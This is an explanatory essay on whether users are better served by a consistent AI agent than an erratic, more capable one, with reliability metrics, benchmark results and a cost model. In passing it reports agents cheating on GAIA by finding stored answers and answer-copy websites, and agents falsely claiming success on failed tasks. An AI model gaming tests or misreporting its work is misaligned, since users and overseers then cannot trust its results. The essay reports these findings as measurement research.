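# Why a consistently reliable AI agent may matter more to users than an occasionally brilliant one

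## What does it mean to prefer a reliable agent to a brilliant one?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database, with limited supervision from the person who set the task. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison thinks of agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes an action, ordinary software performs it, and the model uses the result to write the next action, until the agent completes the task or stops without finishing it. People use agents to fix software, answer customers and book travel.

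Some people who build and study AI agents think an agent that succeeds about 80 percent of the time, within limits its user knows, can be worth more than one that succeeds more often, or sometimes does far better work, but fails without warning. Developers usually compare agents by their average success rate, and a buyer would naturally choose 90 percent over 80, but these people think that choice can be a mistake. Whether they are right depends a good deal on exactly what they are claiming.

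### Why the same agent succeeds today and fails tomorrow

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Two runs of the same task can end differently, which surprises people used to ordinary software. This is partly by design. A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time. For each fragment, it computes a probability for every candidate, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely fragment, so two runs should match.

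Agents often still vary between runs of the same task when their temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used that setting wherever a model allowed it and attributed the remaining variation to the computer systems running the models. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and the order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. This difference matters only when two candidates for the next fragment of text are nearly tied. But an agent may write thousands of fragments in a run, and a change in one can alter the rest. The agent may search for slightly different words, get a different page back, and base every later step on that page. Mistakes also tend to persist, because the model rereads the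 record of its own run before each step. One programmer in *AI agents*, a 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, complained that a model that gets something wrong is "highly prone to repeating that mistake".

### What users can measure, and what they have to find out

The success rate is the share of runs that succeed. Peak success is a more lenient measure, the chance that at least one of several runs of a task succeeds. Researchers write it as pass@k, where k is the number of runs. It suits a user who can try five times and keep the best attempt.

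Consistency means getting the same outcome when the agent runs the same task again. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the Princeton work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a consistent agent to a coworker who is "not right today and wrong tomorrow on the same thing". Their research paper gives the example of an airline's agent that gets the same refund request five times under identical conditions, and approves it three times and denies it twice. An agent that denied every valid refund would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent good.

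Predictability is how well a user, or the agent itself, can tell which runs fail, either in advance or when the result arrives. An agent can be consistent without being predictable, and the reverse is also possible. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" for the mixture of strengths and weaknesses in language models. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, quotes his example from 2024, when leading models could solve complex mathematical problems but could not reliably tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. A model might consistently fail that question and still surprise everyone who saw the failure for the first time. Karpathy thought users could develop "a bit of intuition over time" about where a model is likely to fail, which is a modest kind of predictability.

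Unpredictable failures are harmful because many of them are silent, meaning that the agent delivers a wrong result as if it were right. If an agent stops with an error message, the user loses a few minutes. If it misreads "Friday AM", books a flight on the wrong date and reports that the booking is complete, the user may find out at the airport. The only defence is to check the agent's results, which takes time or money. A driver in the Hacker News discussion described the same problem with a much simpler system, Apple Maps, which had directed them to take an exit for Danville on the way to Chicago. The driver knew the exit was wrong, but had concluded that directions that are usually right but wrong just often enough have to be double-checked every time, which takes more effort than it should.

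Rabanser and colleagues cite a global study by the AI company Anthropic, with over 80,000 participants, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. This category included the burden of verifying answers. Because the study asked about AI in general, it shows that people mind errors and checking, but not whether they would choose a reliable agent over an occasionally brilliant one.

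### Agent A and Agent B

Suppose a user has 100 kinds of task, in equal amounts, and must choose between two agents. Agent A always succeeds on 80 of the kinds and always fails on the other 20. Agent B succeeds 90 percent of the time on every kind, and nothing distinguishes its failed runs from its successful ones.

Agent A succeeds on the same 80 percent of tasks every time, while agent B has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on each task. A's peak success, the share of tasks it solves at least once, stays at 80 percent however often it runs. B's rises to 99 percent with two runs and 99.9 percent with three, provided the runs are independent. But A is more consistent, because two of its runs on the same task always agree, while two runs by B disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

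Suppose a user has one task of each kind. If she knows A's limits, she can give it 80 tasks, do the other 20 herself, and never check A's work. If she gives B all 100, she gets back about 90 right results and 10 wrong ones, mixed together. She can check all of them or accept about ten errors without knowing where they are.

Unlike the agents in this example, real ones are close to certain on some tasks, hopeless on others and erratic in between, and it isn't obvious which kind a given task is. A commenter on Hacker News, simonw, pointed out that people can phrase a request in endless ways, and that it is hard to give them "a concrete, accurate mental model of what the software can and cannot do". A's user also has to relearn which tasks it fails whenever the developer changes the underlying model. Another commenter found that swapping the model usually "completely randomizes the problem space".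 It is therefore a strong assumption that A's user knows the 20 bad kinds, and much of the argument depends on it.

### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version is that users should prefer the consistent agent when success rates are equal. Here A's rival succeeds 80 percent of the time on every kind of task. Rabanser and colleagues take this position, calling an agent that succeeds on a fixed 60 percent of tasks "far more manageable" than one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on everything. They argue that a fixed set of failures lets developers debug the agent and put guardrails around it. A's user can also learn which kinds of task it can do by checking one attempt at each, at least until the model changes, while the erratic agent's user can check a thousand results and still not know whether the next one will be right.

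The reliable agent is not always the better choice. If failures are easy to spot and a fresh attempt is easy to make, the erratic agent is better, because three tries raise its success rate to 99.2 percent while A stays at 80. A reply under serjester (2025), in *AI agents*, another page of the same discussion, illustrated this with TCP, the internet protocol that makes connections dependable over an undependable network by detecting lost data and sending it again. Retrying also works for an agent if something can detect the failure and the failed attempt did no damage, but it is harder after a wrong refund or a deleted file.

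A stronger version of the claim is that users should prefer a consistent agent to one with the same average but a higher peak. If every result is either right or wrong, mentioning the higher peak adds very little, because an inconsistent agent with the same success rate always has one. It can succeed on a second attempt after failing the first, while a perfectly consistent agent gains nothing from trying again. The stronger version is a separate claim only when results differ in quality, so that the inconsistent agent occasionally produces work the consistent one never could.

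One participant in *AI agents*, a developer who had spent six months building a coding agent for use at work, reported that users preferred behaviour they could trust to "superhuman" results 10 percent of the time. Letting the agent work freely across the company's code had produced impressive demonstrations and constant production incidents. The team then moved to narrower workflows with human checkpoints, and user satisfaction went "way up". The story is useful, but it is a poor test of whether users value consistency itself. The commenter is anonymous and gave no figures, and the checkpoints presumably reduced the number of failures as well as the spread in quality, so the two designs probably did not have the same average quality.

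The strongest version is that users should sometimes prefer the consistent agent even to one with a higher average. The 80 percent argument depends on this version, since its conclusion is that the user should pick A at 80 percent over B at 90. Someone could accept both of the milder versions and reject this one without contradiction.

People do make choices like this. In a passage from *Alchemy* that a commenter quoted in the same discussion, the advertising executive Rory Sutherland explains why he ignores his satnav when he has a plane to catch. The satnav recommends the motorway, which is faster on average, but he mostly takes the back roads because he wants the route with the "least-bad worst-case scenario". His choice makes sense because missing a flight would hurt him far more than arriving early would help. On an ordinary trip into town he would have no reason to give up the faster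 road, and a user whose agent makes mistakes that do little harm has no reason to give up B.

The strongest version can also fail when mistakes matter. If A's user does not know which 20 kinds of task it fails, she gets 20 silent failures in her first hundred tasks, where B would have given her 10, so A is the worse agent until she learns its limits. If B could flag its own bad runs on delivery, it would return 90 results to trust and 10 to redo, which beats A outright, even though B would be as inconsistent as before. A's user is therefore giving up ten percentage points in exchange for predictability, and consistency helps because it is one way to get that.

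It also matters whether someone would read the output anyway. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A programmer who already reviews every suggested change may get B's extra successes with almost no additional checking. In an unattended customer-service system, nobody reads the output before it takes effect.

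### Where the claim comes from

The best-known slogan for this idea is the title of Sergey Filimonov's March 2025 essay, *AI agents: Less capability, more reliability, please*. The essay drew more than 250 comments on Hacker News, including one that asked for more capability and less reliability. Filimonov used flight booking as an example and advised developers to pick a single task and make the agent really good at it. That amounts to deliberately building something like Agent A and narrowing it until the product excludes the 20 bad kinds. The Profit Elevator's *The Agent Trilemma* describes a similar trade-off, in which a developer can have only two of general purpose, high stakes and automation, and a narrow agent gives up general purpose.

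Karpathy gave his version in a talk to startup founders in June 2025, in a line recorded by Wang: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". The notation comes from programming, where "any" is true if at least one item in a list is true and "all" requires every item to be true. The first half of the line roughly describes peak success. For repeated runs of one task, the second half describes repeated success, the chance that all k runs succeed (pass^k). B quickly falls behind A on that measure: its chance of succeeding on all three of three runs is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, compared with 80 percent for A. Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that agents able to solve a task still often fail to do so consistently.

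Karpathy's remark only partly supports Agent A. Across all 100 kinds of task, A also fails the "all" test, and it passes only if someone excludes the 20 kinds it cannot do. His own example was a Waymo self-driving car that gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, long before such cars became a product. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the progress from demonstration to product a "march of nines". Something that works 90 percent of the time has only its first nine, and each further nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before. He said the gap between demonstration and product is large where failure has serious consequences, as in driving or serious production software, and he excluded a lot of "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write code they may not read.

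Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton state the strongest version most directly. They would rather have a system whose failures are expected, even if there are more of them, than one that breaks down "rarely but unpredictably". They draw this principle from aviation and nuclear engineering. Their experiments measure how agents behave, not whether users are better off with the first kind of system. The engineering precedent also doesn't quite fit an agent that fails a fifth of the time, because aviation engineers aim for failures that are extremely rare as well as foreseeable. The American regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

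The 80 percent figure has no known single source and is best treated as a practitioners' rule of thumb. Other practitioners make the same case without a number. *Agents Don't Need to Be Smart*, by a developer who builds a document-analysis agent for finance, says only that a reliable agent "does a smaller set of things consistently and fails gracefully". The 80 percent mark is not a strict cutoff. An agent with a lower success rate could still be the better choice if its user knew its limits well and the rival's mistakes were serious enough, and one at 89 percent could be a worse choice than B if its user had no idea which 11 percent of tasks it would fail.

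## How is an agent's consistency measured, and how consistent are current agents?

A success rate cannot show whether an agent is more like Agent A or Agent B. Researchers usually measure success rates on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results, and they often run each task only once. To measure consistency, they have to run every task several times and compare the runs task by task. Several groups have done this since 2024, and the agents they tested were more consistent than a weighted coin but much less consistent than Agent A.

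### Two agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds when it runs a particular task once. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = p^k

Rabanser and colleagues add a score for how well the runs of a task agree with each other:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

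The consistency score equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails on the task, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. To score an agent on a whole benchmark, researchers calculate each quantity for every task and average the results.

Compare Agent A with an erratic agent that has an 80 percent chance of success on every kind of task.

| | Agent A | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
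| pass@8 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| pass^8 | 80% | about 17% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

For Agent A, p is always 1 or 0, and raising either number to a power doesn't change it. For the erratic agent, pass^8 is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17. Its chance of failing all eight runs is less than three in a million.

These formulas have to be applied to each task before the results are averaged. Milletarì and Kundu point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) that applying them to an agent's overall success rate generally gives a different answer. For Agent A, raising the overall rate to the eighth power gives 17 percent, but its actual pass^8 is 80 percent.

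Researchers don't know p exactly, so they have to estimate it from a few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task. Cubing the observed 80 percent gives a pass^3 of 51 percent. A better estimate is the share of all possible sets of three runs that contain only successes. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, which gives 40 percent. In general, with c successes in n runs, this estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Milletarì and Kundu show that it is right on average, while raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a result that is too high on average for any task whose outcome varies.

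For pass@k, the shortcut errs in the other direction, as Chen and colleagues noted in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With one success in five runs, the shortcut gives a pass@3 of 49 percent, while counting the combinations gives 60 percent. Outcome consistency has a similar problem because five runs often agree by luck. The erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average in a five-run test, although its true score is 0.36.

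### What "failure variance" should mean

Anyone who wants an agent with low "failure variance" needs to say which variance they mean. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the result of running a randomly chosen task once has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, for any agent with an 80 percent success rate. Agent A and the erratic agent therefore have the same total variance.

The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, splits this total into variation within tasks and variation between tasks:

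total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, p(1 − p) measures how much repeated runs of that task differ, and the variance of p measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task. The erratic agent has a p of 0.8 on every task, so p(1 − p) is always 0.16 and the variance of p is zero. Agent A has a p of either 1 or 0 on each task, so p(1 − p) is always zero and all of its variance comes from differences in p between tasks. Its p is 0.2 above average on 80 tasks and 0.8 below average on 20, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the same total as for the erratic agent.

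"Failure variance" should mean the variation within tasks, which users cannot plan around however well they know the tasks. Total variance is a poor guide to it. Agent B's total is only 0.09, lower than A's, but all of it is within tasks.

Outcome consistency measures within-task variance on a different scale. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), an agent's score is 1 minus four times its within-task variance. The scores are 1 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.36 for the erratic agent.

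The split also shows why a small benchmark can't measure an agent's success rate precisely. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce the uncertainty from variation within tasks, but not the uncertainty from variation between them, which shrinks only with more tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error of the success rate was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. The success rate of an agent like A, tested on 26 tasks drawn from a larger population, would have a standard error of about 8 points however many times it ran each task.

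### τ-bench and the first measurements of pass^k

The idea of reporting repeated success came from customer service, in a paper from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) argued that pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one good attempt, but not an airline's help desk, where every customer needs the right answer. The paper proposed pass^k for that kind of work.

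τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays a customer with a specific request, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. At the end, software compares the database with the single correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The simulated customer words things differently from run to run, so pass^k also measures how well an agent copes with ordinary variation in conversation.

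GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded in about 61 percent of retail runs and 35 percent of airline runs. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25 percent. That number became the standard example of how inconsistent agents are, but it also shows a good deal of consistency. With a 61 percent chance of success on every task, GPT-4o would have had a pass^8 of about 2 percent. If it had behaved like Agent A, the figure would have been 61 percent. GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and was erratic on others.

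These results are now out of date. Within a year, according to Sierra, the best models were passing 80 percent in retail, and Anthropic had begun to discuss pass^k in the documents it publishes with its models. Rabanser and colleagues also cite an audit of the benchmark by Cuadron and colleagues, which found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. A wrong answer key can distort a measure of consistency, because an agent that does the task correctly every time is marked as failing every time.

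### Twelve measurements of 15 models

The most thorough measurements come from the June 2026 version of a study by Rabanser and colleagues, who divide reliability into four separate dimensions and use twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task agree on success or failure |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action in similar proportions |
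| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and computing stay similar between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools break, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Success rate when data formats and field names change, relative to normal |
| | Wording | Success rate with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
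| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed |
| | Brier score | How far stated confidence is from the actual outcome, run by run |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

The predictability metrics test only how well the agent can judge its own work, not whether a user could foresee its failures, as Agent A's user relies on doing.

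The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench left after the audit, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions are fairly easy for people but require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent ran every task five times. The team also used GPT-4o to reword each task five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they broke tools at random or changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and used GPT-4o to check the record of the run for broken rules. They left safety out of the overall reliability score because a rare disaster would barely change an average.

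The main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly in two years, while success rates climbed steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

#### How consistent the outcomes were

The team corrected its measure of outcome consistency after the first preprint, so older figures from the study are best ignored. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the paper, the original formula mixed two definitions of variance that differ by a factor of 5/4 when there are five runs. Any task with both successes and failures scored slightly below zero, and the software rounded the score up to zero. So an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got the same score as one that succeeded in three. With the corrected formula, they score 0.36 and 0.04.

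The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The folder they worked in contained the answers, file names revealed which benchmark it was, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The final version prevents this.

Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on the corrected scale. One agent with a success rate of exactly 80 percent has a consistency of 0.85, which is closer to the 1 that Agent A would score in a five-run test than to the erratic agent's 0.49 or so. If the dashboard weights the two benchmarks equally, about 70 percent of the variance in this agent's results lies between tasks, and two of its runs on the same task disagree about 9 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe consistency as low across all models. That seems a little harsh for the best agents, though a company answering thousands of refund requests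 would still notice a 9 percent disagreement rate.

The outcome scores in an older table, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, are all multiples of 1/26. The uncorrected formula would produce such scores from 26 tasks, so they are probably the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. If so, the 13 agents in the table had consistent outcomes on 31 to 77 percent of tasks. One agent with a success rate of 78.5 percent had consistent outcomes on half of the tasks. That share would have been about 30 percent if its chance of success had been the same on every task.

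Agents were more consistent in which actions they chose than in the order they took them, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". The amount of computing agents used also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA, and this makes a company's bill hard to predict.

#### Are larger models less consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but an agent that fails every time also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The weakest agent on the dashboard succeeds only 17 percent of the time, yet its consistency score of 0.80 is higher than those of most other agents.

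Dividing within-task variance by total variance gives a fairer comparison between strong and weak agents. This ratio is roughly a quarter to just over a third for the four agents on the dashboard with success rates of about 75 to 80 percent, and about a third to more than half for the other eleven. On this rough calculation, the agents that succeed more often are also more consistent.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a much clearer advantage for a stronger model in diagnosing the causes of faults. For 32 to 36 percent of cases, agents using the weaker model, Luna, succeeded in some of their three runs but not all. With the stronger model, Sol, that share was only 7 to 8 percent. The share of cases solved at least once rose by just 2 to 7 percentage points, so the stronger model mainly improved consistency. The result covers only one kind of task, with three runs per case, but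 it is enough to rule out a general law that more capable models are less consistent.

#### Confidence, broken tools and reworded requests

Calibration improved markedly in recent models. When a newer model gives its confidence as 80 percent, its success rate is more likely to be near 80, although on τ-bench the agents remained overconfident. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, improved much less, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest models. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence after every run is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its user can't tell from the confidence scores which results to check.

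The dashboard's agent with the 80 percent success rate is close to that case. Its discrimination score is 0.54, meaning that when one of its successes is compared with one of its failures, it was more confident about the success only 54 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The best score on the dashboard is 0.75. On τ-bench, keeping only the results an agent was most confident about generally did no better than keeping results at random, with modest exceptions for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Users of most of these agents would therefore have to learn from experience which tasks their agent tends to fail.

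Nearly all the agents coped well with broken tools, but the test was fairly mild. The researchers made 20 percent of tool calls fail, but in their published code the surrounding software retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. Only about 2 percent of calls would reach the agent as failures. Rewording the request caused more trouble. Scores for robustness to wording range from 0.76 to 0.96 on the dashboard, so the worst affected agent lost about a quarter of its successes when requests were reworded.

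The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong amounts in charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what people use agents for, and 26 airline tasks is a very small sample. The team tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different one might change the results. GPT-4o's safety judgments could be unreliable. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. None of the models is newer than May 2026, so the study doesn't show how the latest ones behave.

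### Why do agents vary on computer tasks?

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested three possible explanations for why an agent completes a task on one run and fails it on another: randomness in the model, unclear instructions and changing plans. They used OSWorld, a benchmark on which agents operate desktop software and websites much as a person would. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36 percent in all ten, so its results varied between runs on roughly two tasks in five.

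To remove the randomness from three open models, the researchers set the temperature to zero and used a method of computation that avoids the rounding differences caused by other requests on the server. The share of tasks solved in all three runs, called pass^3, rose from 12.5 to 18 percent for OpenCUA and from 15 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22 to 17 percent for Qwen. None became fully consistent, since the computer they were operating could still behave slightly differently each time. Even cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61 to 56 percent. The researchers think some randomness may help an agent adapt to small changes.

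Clearer instructions helped more. Many OSWorld tasks are ambiguous, so an agent may guess the user's intent correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45 to 58 percent, Claude's from 61 to 67 and Kimi 2.5's from 36 to 38. In another test, a simulated user explained what was wrong after a failed attempt and let the agent retry up to five times. Pass^3 then reached 63 percent for GPT-5, 71 for Claude and 63 for Kimi. Telling the agent only that its attempt had failed helped less.

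These gains are probably larger than a real user could get, because the researchers took the clarifications from the software that grades the tasks, and few users could describe in advance exactly what they will accept. Still, the experiment shows that some of an agent's apparent inconsistency comes from vague requests, which users can make more specific.

The researchers also gave agents a plan drawn from their earlier attempts at the same task. Over two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 58 to 65 percent and Kimi's from 38 to 42. Claude's dropped from 67 to 63 and then recovered to 66. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans were incomplete because it often solved tasks with code, which made its mistakes harder to spot.

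### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

A benchmark can give almost the same average every time while many individual results change. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times with each of five models. The benchmark consists of long professional tasks, which software marks as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The share of tasks that changed category was 18 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 for Claude Opus 5, 24 for Muse Spark 1.2, 28 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet the average score over all tasks rose by no more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, for any model. When tasks were repeated, scores tended to fall on those that had passed the first time and rise on those that had failed, so the changes largely cancelled out.

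*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on operations research problems, such as finding the best plan under constraints. The success rate at each level of difficulty varied only modestly over three runs, but the agent solved 47 of the 107 tasks at least once and only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times. A company that looked only at the averages would think its product was stable, even though customers who repeated a task would often get a different result.

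Sediqin and colleagues also split the variance for Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks into 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. This means 78 percent of the variation reflected real differences between tasks, close to the roughly 70 percent for the 80 percent agent on the Princeton dashboard. The within-task variation was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and results on half of the tasks hardly varied. But of the 24 tasks that Sonnet passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time.

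Measurements like these can also vary between campaigns. Sediqin and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in two separate campaigns with the same settings. Results varied between runs on 25 percent of the 87 tasks in one campaign, and on 46 percent of the 50 tasks in the other, which they had drawn from those 87. At the 25 percent rate, a random draw of 50 should have contained about 13 tasks with varying results, but they found 23. Five runs per task are enough to show that agents vary, but not to rank two models whose figures are close.

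The ranking also depends on the tasks. The researchers repeated their analysis on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 hard command-line tasks, using runs from a public leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol, the steadiest of the five models on Agents' Last Exam, was one of the two least steady on Terminal-Bench, where its results varied between runs on 42 percent of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, also varied on 42 percent. It passed 43 of the 66 tasks in its first run but failed 21 of those 43 at least once in the next four runs. Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench (27 percent against 36) but more on Agents' Last Exam (38 against 22). The companies that submitted the leaderboard runs chose their own scaffolds and settings, so some of these differences may have little to do with the models.

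Some failures do happen every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, includes a group of tasks on which the agent should depart from its usual course. Of 13 agents, 11 never got all three attempts right on any of these tasks, and the best did so on 11 percent. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on another group, where the right decision was to stop, solving each task in either all three attempts or none. A user could learn not to give an agent tasks from the first group, as Agent A's user does with the 20 kinds it handles badly.

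She would learn much more slowly if the agent told her it had succeeded. Sediqin and colleagues compared what agents reported at the end of their runs with what they had done. On the 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam that they could mark again, Opus 5 wrongly claimed success on 17 and Sonnet 4.6 on 55, although about half of Sonnet 4.6's cases were milder overstatements. Among newer models, Opus 5.5 made 6 false claims and Sonnet 5.5 made 4. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol reported success in 63 percent of its failed runs, and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 31 percent.

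## When is an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time worth more than one that succeeds more often?

Agent A completes fewer tasks than Agent B, so it can be worth more only if it saves its user time in other ways. She may spend less time checking results or dealing with mistakes she failed to catch.

### What each agent costs its user

Suppose there are 100 tasks, one of each kind, and each takes 30 minutes by hand. Doing them all by hand takes 3,000 minutes.

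A's user knows which 20 tasks A can't do. She does those herself in 600 minutes and uses A's results for the other 80 without checking them.

B's user gets about ten wrong results but doesn't know which ones they are. If she spends c minutes checking each result, and always notices a mistake, she spends 100c minutes on checking and 300 minutes on redoing the ten failed tasks. A costs less when

600 < 100c + 300

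so A is the better agent if a check takes more than 3 minutes.

She could also use B's results without checking them. Suppose each mistake she misses adds F minutes of work later, for her or someone else. Ten mistakes add 10F minutes, so A is better if F is more than 60.

B's user can choose whether to check its work, so A is better only if it takes less time than B does either way. If a check takes 5 minutes and a missed mistake wastes 120, B takes 800 minutes with checking and 1,200 without, so A is better at 600. If a check takes only 2 minutes, B takes 500 minutes with checking and is better than A, however much time a missed mistake would waste. B is therefore the better choice for a programmer whose automatic tests catch mistakes with almost no effort. The programmer can also let B try again when it fails.

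The same reasoning works for tasks of any length. If B's user checks everything, A is worth more when a check takes longer than B's lead in success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. B leads by 10 percentage points, and 10 percent of 30 minutes is 3 minutes. If she checks nothing, A is worth more when a missed mistake loses her more time than the task takes by hand multiplied by the ratio of A's failure rate to B's. A fails twice as often as B, which gives 2 × 30 = 60 minutes.

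The model leaves out the time it takes to write requests. Including it would help A slightly, because A's user writes only 80. At five minutes per request, A would win if a check took more than 2 minutes. But A's user may be too cautious. If she also does ten tasks by hand that A could have done, she spends another 300 minutes, and A wins only if a check takes more than 6 minutes.

It is less realistic to assume that a check always finds the mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which a longer look misses fewer mistakes but never gets the number to zero. Let m be the average time needed to find a mistake that is there, and R the time needed to repair it. Checking is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate q is above

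q* = m / (F − R)

and the best length for a check is then m × ln(q / q*) minutes. Suppose that finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average, and that missing one costs ten hours. B's user should then spend about 12 minutes on each result, and nearly one of the ten mistakes will still get past her. Her total comes to about 2,000 minutes. That is better than doing everything by hand but more than three times the cost of A.

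In this model, improving B doesn't reduce the number of missed mistakes until B is good enough to use without checking. Lijo shows that a user who knows the error rate spends less time checking a better agent, so she catches a smaller share of its mistakes and misses the same number. If B's success rate rose from 90 to 95 percent, its user would save time but still miss nearly one mistake per 100 tasks.

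### When A's failures come as a surprise

A loses its whole advantage if its user doesn't know which 20 tasks it will fail. She then has to check all 100 results and redo 20 tasks, which takes 100c + 600 minutes. With B, she would spend 300 minutes less, however long each check takes.

Most users would know some but not all of an agent's limits. Let s be the share of A's 20 failures that the user foresees. If she does those tasks by hand and uses the other results unchecked, she spends 600s + 20(1 − s)F minutes. When she foresees half of the failures or fewer, she misses at least as many mistakes as B's user and does extra work by hand, so A can't save her more time than B. The table shows how many failures she has to foresee for A to save more time when a check takes 5 minutes.

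| Cost of a missed mistake | Cheapest way to use B | Share of failures A's user must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 600 minutes, no checking | 100%, for a tie |
| 80 minutes | 800 minutes, with or without checking | more than 80% |
| 120 minutes | 800 minutes, with checking | more than 89% |
| 240 minutes | 800 minutes, with checking | more than 95% |
| 600 minutes | 800 minutes, with checking | more than 98% |

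Serious mistakes can favor B, although people usually give them as the reason for preferring an agent like A. If mistakes are serious and checks are fairly quick, B's user checks everything, which limits her total time to 800 minutes. A's user has no such limit. When a missed mistake takes up ten hours, A saves her time over B only if it surprises her less than about once in every 300 tasks. She could check A's results as well, but that would take her at least 1,000 minutes.

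She can learn A's limits by checking every kind of task once, provided that A always succeeds or always fails on each kind. With 5-minute checks, the first round of 100 tasks takes her 300 minutes longer than it would have with B. Each later round saves 200 minutes, so she is ahead by the end of the third, unless the developer changes the model in the meantime. With a real agent, one success on each kind of task proves much less. Lijo calculates that the number of error-free checks needed to be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below some limit is about 3 divided by that limit. For a limit of 0.9 percent, that is roughly 340 checks without a mistake.

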